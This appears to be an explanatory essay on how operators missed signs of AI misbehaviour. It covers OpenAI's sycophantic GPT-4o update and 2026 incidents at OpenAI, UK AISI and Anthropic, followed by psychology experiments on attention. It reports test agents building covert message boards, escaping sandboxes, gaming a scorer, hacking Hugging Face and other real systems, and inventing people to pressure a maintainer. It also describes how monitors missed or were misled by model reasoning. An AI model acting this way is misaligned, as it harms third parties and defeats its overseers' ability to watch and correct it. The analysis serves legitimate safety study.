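People can also be surprised by what a system tends to do, or what others use it for, even when its abilities have barely changed. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update mainly made the model more likely to write such replies unasked, since earlier versions could presumably have written them on request.

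OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the update. Automated tests of the model's personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, and a comparison of their reactions with those of other users suggested that they liked it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each new model before release said that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI chose to release the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease.

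The users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial with users also relied partly on such ratings, so approval would have tended to rise whether the answers had become more useful or only more flattering. The testers' unease was vague, but it was not subject to this bias.

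OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage is not malicious, and may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI wrote that it had seen more people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this use "wasn't a primary focus" at the time.

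This fits the idea that operators who regard an AI as a tool attend to correct answers and deliberate misuse. But OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for the model discouraged it, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. People in the company therefore understood the danger, but OpenAI did not yet use their work when deciding whether to approve a release. The failure seems to have come more from how OpenAI weighed its evidence than from how it thought of ChatGPT.

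Users noticed the change at once. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, describes their complaints. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had seen enough of the problem to change the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model.

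It took only three days because the flattery was obvious in single replies. A gradual effect would have been harder to see. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A short trial can't show how months of being agreed with affect people, only whether they like it.

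OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy before release and committed to blocking launches based on testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It still expects its tests to lag sometimes behind what it learns from people's use of the model.

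## The message board OpenAI's agents built, May to July 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart were leaving one another messages on an internal server. This was a more definite sign of trouble than the company had in 2025, when testers of its flattering update felt that something was off but could not say what. One team noticed the messages in late May and security responders noticed them in late June, but the tests continued. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

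All this happened in training and testing, where the agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. But OpenAI was still the agents' operator, because it had built them, was running them and could have stopped them.

### A note asking for a file

An agent here is a copy of a model that does a task on its own by running commands on a computer. OpenAI gave each agent a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that often had no internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, its internal package-management service. Many agents used the same login.

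The message board grew out of tasks that agents could not do. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using online documents that it could not reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them and failed, but left a file on the service in the process. On 12 May another agent, which lacked a protein database, left a note there that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The agent doubted that this would work, writing "but likely no" in its reasoning, which appears in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The next day other agents found such notes and added their own requests.

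The agents could leave notes using a valid login for a service that OpenAI had told them to use, so an alarm for break-ins would not have gone off. OpenAI had designed its controls to prevent unauthorised outside connections, visits to forbidden destinations, and network activity that it could not trace to a model. Its published list of these risks does not mention agents communicating with each other inside the network.

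OpenAI already knew that its models could communicate. It trains them to split up work and exchange results through a tool made for that purpose, and it now believes that the agents generalised from this training when they improvised their own channels. But nobody had planned for agents on separate tasks to communicate through a server for software packages.

### What staff saw in May and June

By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with the help of tips on the message board. Around the same time, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an internal team saw several cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI mentions this team in one sentence, without identifying it or explaining what its members thought they were seeing, whom they told, or whether they tried to stop anything.

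By June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness and bring back a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. On 26 June, agents taking this test gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to see which will answer. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

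The responders had the facts right, including the message board, but apparently did not see why they mattered. They had still got further than the IT administrator at the hypothetical letting firm, who never suspected the office assistant. Competent hackers sweep ports, so a port sweep during a hacking test has an innocent explanation, and the staff may have concluded that the alarm went off because the test was working. This is a guess, because OpenAI has not published their reasons. If it is right, staff overlooked an unexpected behaviour because it came mixed with the ability they were trying to measure.

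### The outage and the repair

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed Artifactory and made it unavailable. Responders investigated the next day and found an unauthorised user account, new repositories, and plug-ins that could run commands. They concluded that somebody or something had taken control of the service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July OpenAI blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator powers, removed the shared login from new runs, started a rebuilt server, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

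OpenAI repaired the security fault quickly and fairly thoroughly. The rebuild also erased the message board, but only as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know that the board existed or understand the significance of agents communicating, although responders had described the board eight days earlier. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, later wrote on X that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that their working theory was "wildly different" from what the company knows now.

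News reports in early August, however, gave the impression that the people who restarted the tests knew the agents had been cooperating. The reports followed a talk by OpenAI at Black Hat, a security conference. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had cleared the board and believed it had fixed the problem. The accounts are compatible if some of the staff knew and their leaders didn't. Where they conflict, the later one deserves more weight because it is more specific and reflects less well on the company, though both come from OpenAI.

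In a letter to OpenAI, the Texas congressman Greg Casar listed the signals of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July and wrote that "in each case, evaluations were allowed to continue". This is a little unfair about July, when OpenAI paused some tests for about two days. But it restarted them without dealing with the agents' behaviour.

The repair changed the server and wiped the message board, but it left the model as it was. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks when agents had the board and unintended internet access. Training of this kind rewards whatever led to a correct answer, and OpenAI later found that the more serious forms of unauthorised sharing between agents had risen sharply over one of the training runs that produced the prototype. The model's weights still held what training had reinforced. On 8 July its agents found another way to leave notes on the rebuilt service,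 using folder names instead of files.

### From the restart to the connection with Hugging Face

For twelve days after the restart nobody at OpenAI seems to have known that anything was wrong with its tests.

| July 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 10 | Found 14 Hugging Face logins that users had left exposed online, and shared them | |
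| 11–13 | Ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained wide control of some of its systems, and copied private data and code | Hugging Face locked them out on the 13th |
| 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a security incident, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | Took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
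| 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

On 17 July OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which was natural because it stored data there and had no evidence yet that its own tests were involved. The alert of 19 July, about unusual activity with Artifactory logins, still did not point to Hugging Face. The connection emerged when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They passed these on to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

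OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the testing organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

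Most of the agents on the board had a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them are in this group, in some cases because the specified weakness doesn't allow a break-in. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved.

Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the academic paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. OpenAI was mistaken about what the agents were doing, and they were mistaken about the scoring. OpenAI's version of the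 test didn't check how they had obtained the flags, so they could have got full marks for the ones they had already calculated.

The board let the agents work as a group. One agent with a large budget sent others hundreds of assignments. Agents passed on their notes before they ran out of time, and some risked failing their own tasks to try an experiment for the rest. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability, even a long-lived one, probably could not have. In effect, the agents had built themselves a scaffold with shared memory, shared tools and hundreds of simultaneous attempts. ExploitGym measures what one isolated agent can do. From the evening of 8 July, OpenAI was running a connected group of agents while it thought it was testing isolated ones, and it would not have seen the difference in the scores it collected.

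Chance may have limited the harm. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed them but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know of the attack, so the shutdown was not a response to it.

### What the outside investigators could not see

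OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its premises for the three investigators, then invited them back twice to look at more data, for a total of six days. The investigators credit the company for this and say the additional data greatly improved their report. Fortune (2026), however, asked why OpenAI had allowed only six days, why it had confined the inquiry to the attack on Hugging Face, and why it had not let the investigators use the model mainly responsible. On the last point, OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use the model either.

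Wijk and colleagues are a good source on the agents, since they estimate that their records cover a little over 90 per cent of what agents did on the board in the main period. They supply almost no evidence about the staff, mainly because the scope of their investigation was restricted. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later. The earlier message boards in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the company's investigation and repairs were out of scope. Wijk and colleagues also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out and did not check its claims.

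What they say about the agents also calls for some caution. The records were far too long to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that they had been misled. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, but the investigators state that, apart from redactions they mention, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues add that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

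Cotra later said she had badly misunderstood the incident at first. When she saw news reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other, she thought they were garbled descriptions of something ordinary, such as the summaries an agent writes for itself when its memory fills up, or agents occasionally running into each other's files. She pictured a few agents escaping separately and assumed they had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Even the investigators, who had the data, believed until their third visit that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in some large project rather than the name of an agent.

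Cotra investigates AI misbehaviour professionally, takes the possibility of an AI takeover seriously, and does not regard these systems as mere tools. She still interpreted the first reports in terms of things she already knew. Her situation is only loosely comparable to that of OpenAI's staff, because she had only second-hand reports, while the responders of 27 June had seen the board itself. But her mistake suggests that an operator who expects AI agents to misbehave can still fail to recognise a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

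### Did the staff think of the agents as tools?

No published document shows anyone at OpenAI reasoning that the agents were only tools. The company's technical report contains none of its employees' reasoning, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. Any argument that people at OpenAI regarded the agents as tools therefore has to rest on what those people did.

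The best evidence that OpenAI's staff regarded the agents as tools is the restart of 7 July. Agents had taken control of an internal server, created accounts for themselves and installed programs on it. If a human contractor had done this, the security team would surely have wanted to know why before giving him access to a new server. OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used and started more copies of the same models two days later. Staff may have seen the agents' conduct as a result of the flaw, as a flood results from a burst pipe, but the restart is explained equally well if they were in a hurry.

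Other facts suggest that OpenAI did not regard its models as tools, at least not in the simple sense that they do only what their users direct. It had trained the prototype to be persistent and to work with other agents. It was also testing whether its models could break into computers, so it expected them to do dangerous things, and it had built sandboxes to contain them. People who held the simple view would not have needed most of these precautions.

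A narrower expectation fits the facts better. OpenAI's staff may have thought of each run as a separate measurement of an agent that had no contact with the others. The sandboxes reflected this idea, and the controls addressed only risks between a single agent and the outside world. Someone who thought this way would see a message on Artifactory as an oddity in one run, and would not ask how many other agents were reading it. The staff may also have had a fixed idea of Artifactory. Everyone knew it as the source of software packages, much as Christianson's emergency teams knew the broken bag as the thing that gave the boy oxygen.

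### Reports that did not travel

The most directly supported explanation is that people who knew about the message board did not get the news to people who could act on it. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" and writes that some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". (The technical report, published the same day, has "could" instead of "should".) The company has since written rules on who must respond to such signs and who can stop a run.

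This explains the restart well. The leaders who approved the repair were dealing with a compromised server, and by OpenAI's account nobody had told them that agents were using it to cooperate. If they had known, they might have asked whether a new server would stop the agents or only slow them down.

This explanation accounts less well for May and June. A message stays within a team either because something blocks it or because nobody thinks it is worth sending. The on-call staff on 27 June were not waiting for information from anyone, and they decided that the run could continue. To explain that decision, we would need to know what they thought the message board was, or what they stood to lose by stopping the run.

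OpenAI writes that the behaviour of agents does not "always fit neatly" into the usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security team looks for an intruder and a flaw, while a research team looks for faults in the model or the task. Agents that cooperate across separate tests are a security problem caused by training, so each team could deal with the part it recognises and leave the rest to someone else. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI presents it as a lesson and gives no example of a report that was mishandled for this reason.

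### Cheating as an everyday nuisance

Developers call the agents' behavior reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI says the problem is common and exists in all current leading models. Most cases are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website, and the company has patched the vast majority of those it has observed. It also notes that users sometimes want a model to find a shortcut.

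A team that constantly deals with reward hacking can readily classify new behaviour as more of the same, fix the task, and carry on. An agent that leaves a note asking for a missing file looks like a mild case. In late May, the team could have seen the board, taken it for another way of cheating, and added it to a list. Similarly, doctors who saw bleeding around an infant's brain could attribute it to a familiar disease.

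The routine-cheating explanation also relies on a frame, but one that has nothing to do with tools. A researcher who thinks of models as determined cheats and one who thinks of them as faulty software would put the note in the same category. The explanation is consistent with the hypothesis that people see what they have a category for, but it doesn't support the claim that "tool" is the category responsible. There is no direct evidence for this explanation either, beyond OpenAI's remarks about how common the problem is.

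Agents also improvised channels outside Artifactory. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into another message board, where they exchanged tips on cheating in the tests OpenAI was giving them. Such behaviour appeared in several places, so somebody who compared the cases could have seen a pattern that no single case revealed.

### Tests that nobody was watching

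OpenAI had programs that read the models' written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct. These programs covered many of its main training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in which the attack took place. In their reasoning, some agents wrote that they were attacking a third party without authorisation but continued, while others called the attack unethical and refused to join. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for.

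Even a crude random check of the agents' records would have had a fair chance of revealing the board. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents in these tests (the investigators say at least tens of thousands) and 1,200 of them had used the board, one record in 25 would have mentioned it. A random sample of 50 records would then have had an 87 per cent chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.96<sup>50</sup>). Many of the records are millions of words or word fragments long, so another AI would have had to read them.

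OpenAI had removed the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do, but this also changed how they tended to behave. It later found that a model's rate of attacks on the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. The set-up that best revealed what the models could do was therefore also the one in which they were most likely to attack, and the monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on it.

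Missing monitors help explain why the agents could work undisturbed from 8 to 19 July, but they don't explain the earlier failures. A team saw the board in late May without those monitors, and on 27 June a different monitor worked as intended and people investigated.

OpenAI's executives may have known about the lack of monitoring. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the opening of a New York Times report based on internal messages and the accounts of two employees. Months before the attack, the two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. The employees say that no new security measures followed.

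If this account is accurate, employees understood the gap and reported it to people who could have closed it but chose not to. The employees' warning was about missing oversight in general, and the published opening does not mention the message board. But the same pressure could explain why the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June and why the tests resumed so soon after the repair. If so, OpenAI staff's beliefs about the agents hardly mattered, because stopping would have been expensive regardless.

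### The evidence that is still missing

These explanations are compatible, and different ones may hold for different dates. The team in late May most likely did not raise an alarm because cheating was routine. The on-call staff on 27 June probably saw what they expected from a hacking test. The leaders on 5 July lacked a fact that others in the company had. Schedule pressure may have contributed each time. Only the claims about the leaders and schedule pressure have any written evidence behind them.

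The May team's messages and the on-call staff's notes could settle much of this, but OpenAI has published neither. A note reading "more reward hacking" would favour one explanation, while an unanswered email to a manager would favour another. In September Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) called the company's answers to Congress insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs members had requested. The same month Senator Josh Hawley demanded details in a Senate investigation of the breach, which Solender and Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*.

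Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that around the start of October OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had helped it investigate the incident, along with a colleague on the safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact and says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that dismissals like theirs were making staff afraid to speak up. OpenAI says all three had repeatedly broken its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

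## Tests that reached real systems at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2026

In the two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, two more organisations announced that AI models had acted against real people or companies during their tests. They were the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both had been measuring how well the models could hack, so neither can have thought them harmless, but they were surprised by whom the models targeted and how far they went.

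### A test with the internet switched on

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to break in and find a hidden piece of data. From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test across 10 runs. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to invited organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine runs to Mythos 5.

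| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the 19. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure one of the project's maintainers into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In another case, an agent left messages and login details for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents used them, much as OpenAI's agents had used their message board.

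AISI was testing whether agents could break into computers and had never before seen one try to manipulate real people. A score for finding the hidden data would not have reflected that attempt.

AISI had some reason to expect trouble. On 21 July, four days before the test began, it reported cheating in all its cyber evaluations and warned that more capable models "could find unforeseen ways to cheat". It also explained that its staff read transcripts by hand to make sure cheating had not inflated the published scores. This supports the idea that operators watch for what matters to a system's stated job, though a careful reader checking for cheats might well have noticed an agent writing to strangers.

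AISI's own, simpler explanation is that it had weighed the risk of internet access for earlier models, found it acceptable, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". The Navy's 75-foot rule for torpedoes had gone out of date in a similar way. AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

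### The alarm and the search of old transcripts

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent triggered this general monitoring by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. Nobody had built a monitor for the test itself. The testing team began reading the agent's records within minutes, found the malicious code, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned behaviour had been going on, in one run or another, since 25 July.

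The alarm depended on how the agent connected to GitHub, not on what it did there. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, which the test allowed, the monitor might have had nothing to flag. Once alerted, AISI's staff did better than OpenAI's on-call staff in June, who found the message board and let the run continue. But AISI's staff had an advantage, because OpenAI had disclosed its incident a week earlier.

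AISI then began searching its old evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing close to four million messages. Neither iTnews nor AISI's incident report gives a result. The result matters because AISI describes the behaviour as new, and an organisation without a monitor for such behaviour cannot tell from memory whether it also happened before July.

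Once AISI knew to look for unsanctioned attacks of this kind, it could test for them directly. By 28 September it had a simulated version, in which it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's records

Anthropic had no alarm and started looking because of OpenAI's disclosure, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 23 July it began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

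In September Anthropic (2026) published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident. The July review had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. The first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

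| Model | What it did | When | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's systems and read one person's data | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | Probably April 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Between April and July 2026 | 24 July 2026 |
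| Internal research model | Broke into a system next to its intended target | Apparently June 2026 | 24 July 2026 |

Only the January date is firm. Anthropic's July report dates "the earliest incidents" to April, a phrase that probably refers to Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models it covers. The June date comes from a mention of the month in the research model's written reasoning. If these dates are right, the first incident went unnoticed for about seven months and the others for between a few weeks and about three months.

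All four happened in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, and neither company knew it was open.

Anthropic already had the evidence in its files, and finding most of it took a day once somebody asked whether Claude had reached the internet. The three incidents found in July involved six of 141,006 runs, so reading a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of turning up any of the six. Random checks would have worked far better at OpenAI, where a much larger share of runs had used the message board.

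### What the models made of their surroundings

Anthropic's July report called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Claude had been told it was in a simulation, had written in its reasoning that it was, and had apparently attacked real systems by mistake. In September Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. By then its researchers had replayed parts of the runs with altered evidence to see what changed the models' behaviour.

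Two of the four models had not described the internet as simulated. Opus 4.7 wrote that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise. In replays, it acted against the company about 69 per cent of the time. Further proof that the company was real left that rate almost unchanged, but a notice forbidding access cut it to about 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. The early version of Opus 4.6 also treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. It had tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the run going.

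Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic showed the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly written this about 1 per cent of the time. The researchers then replayed the moment before it committed to publishing the package, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. It wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent, but went ahead about as often as before. It dropped the plan only when told outright that it had reached the public internet.

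In Mythos 5's case, the supposed simulation therefore looks more like a justification than a cause. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AISI's incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. In simulated versions of the test, the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

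The belief seems to have mattered more for the internal research model. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. In replays, it always stopped when Anthropic's researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the target was real, and never stopped when the sentence said that the internet was simulated. Without either sentence, it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so it was lucky that the model stopped the first time.

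### What the staff took for granted

In early April, Anthropic put security ahead of other work and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Staff watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but software generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Staff also relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

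Anthropic's July report suggests why, noting that a test with only fictional scenarios may seem low-risk because nothing in it is real. Staff knew that Claude could hack, but if they thought this way, they misjudged the setting and assumed there was nothing real for it to attack. However, no published messages show staff reasoning like this, and the division of work would explain the open connection equally well, since each company could have assumed that the other had checked it. Believing that the test was sealed cannot explain what happened at AISI, which had turned on internet access itself.

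Anthropic had also seen a weak signal about Mythos 5 before release. It trained two versions and rewarded one of them for accepting failure on impossible tasks. The other version scored slightly worse on behavioural tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic chose this second version because employees found it much more usable, and now considers that decision a mistake. OpenAI had similarly approved its flattering update because people liked using it.

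### Did the systems do what they were asked?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the agents did what they were asked. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it ..." she said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She sees the incidents as the old problem of reward hacking, and thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind an incident. The agents' instructions support her view. Anthropic had told Claude to attack and set no limits on where, and errors in some of AISI's prompts led agents to conclude that they could not solve the challenge within its scope.

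But AISI's agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Models given much the same task also behaved very differently. In Anthropic's simulated version of an impossible challenge, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. The instructions alone can't account for that gap. Mitchell's reading is also close to the tool frame, since it treats the outcome as something people directed. She uses it to hold people responsible, and they can be responsible even if the instructions don't explain everything the system did. Anthropic's July report leaned toward a similar reading, and only the later experiments showed how much depended on the model.

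Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, puts more weight on the agents' choices. The agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. He thinks this tendency may be hard to remove, because it appears in models from several developers that have strong financial reasons to get rid of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. However, training seems to help. Two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs in the same simulation, and only after concluding that the setting was fake. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world.

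Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to grouping the incidents together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandboxes, Anthropic's had internet access by accident, and AISI's had it on purpose. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said. If he is right, the most direct remedy for operators is to monitor their agents. AISI ended its incident within an hour of an alert, and each of Anthropic's runs lasted at least ten hours, long enough for somebody to step in.

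OpenAI's alert in June showed that monitoring alone would not have been enough. A monitor can also misinterpret a situation in the same way as the model it watches. When Anthropic ran one of its existing AI monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat them as having no real consequences. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half.

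## Experiments on what a label does to attention and checking

Anthropic's researchers measured how far a model's reasoning misled their monitor by running the monitor on the same actions with and without the reasoning. Nobody can make this comparison with the people in the case histories. OpenAI's on-call staff investigated the message board once, on 27 June, and no second group saw the same board under a different description. But psychologists and economists have run similar comparisons elsewhere, varying what an object is used for, what people are looking for, and whether a document supposedly comes from an AI tool or an AI employee.

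### The box of tacks

In the 1930s the German psychologist Karl Duncker gave people candles, matches, tacks and small boxes, and asked them to fix the candles upright to a door. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door as shelves. People who received the boxes full of the candles, matches and tacks solved the problem less often than people who received them empty. Duncker called this functional fixedness.

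Duncker tested only a handful of people. In 1952 the psychologist Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 people, who each had 20 minutes. Of the 28 given empty boxes, 24 (86 per cent) found the solution, compared with 12 of the 29 given full ones (41 per cent). Both groups had the same objects, so the difference came from whether the boxes were being used as containers when people first saw them.

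Naming an object can weaken the effect. In 1966 Sam Glucksberg and Robert Weisberg put written labels on the objects, and people solved the problem faster when one label named the box. The label presumably made them see the box as a separate object rather than just packaging for the tacks.

Adamson's subjects were looking for a new use for something, which makes them more like testers than like people who watch a system at work. The scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals were in a similar position, since they had used their software to design medicines for years without asking what else it could design. Monitoring an AI agent is easier in one respect, because the agent may demonstrate the new use, whereas Adamson's subjects had to find it themselves. But unlike those subjects, a person monitoring an agent usually doesn't know that there is a problem to solve.

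### Gorillas and lung scans

*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, in which Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to count the passes in a basketball video. Most could count accurately, but many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. People were more likely to notice the gorilla, which was black, if they were following the players in black rather than those in white, and less likely if the counting task was harder.

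In 2013, Trafton Drew and two colleagues tried this on 24 experienced radiologists, who searched five lung scans for nodules, small bright spots that may be cancer. Each scan had an average of ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a dark gorilla that was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*.

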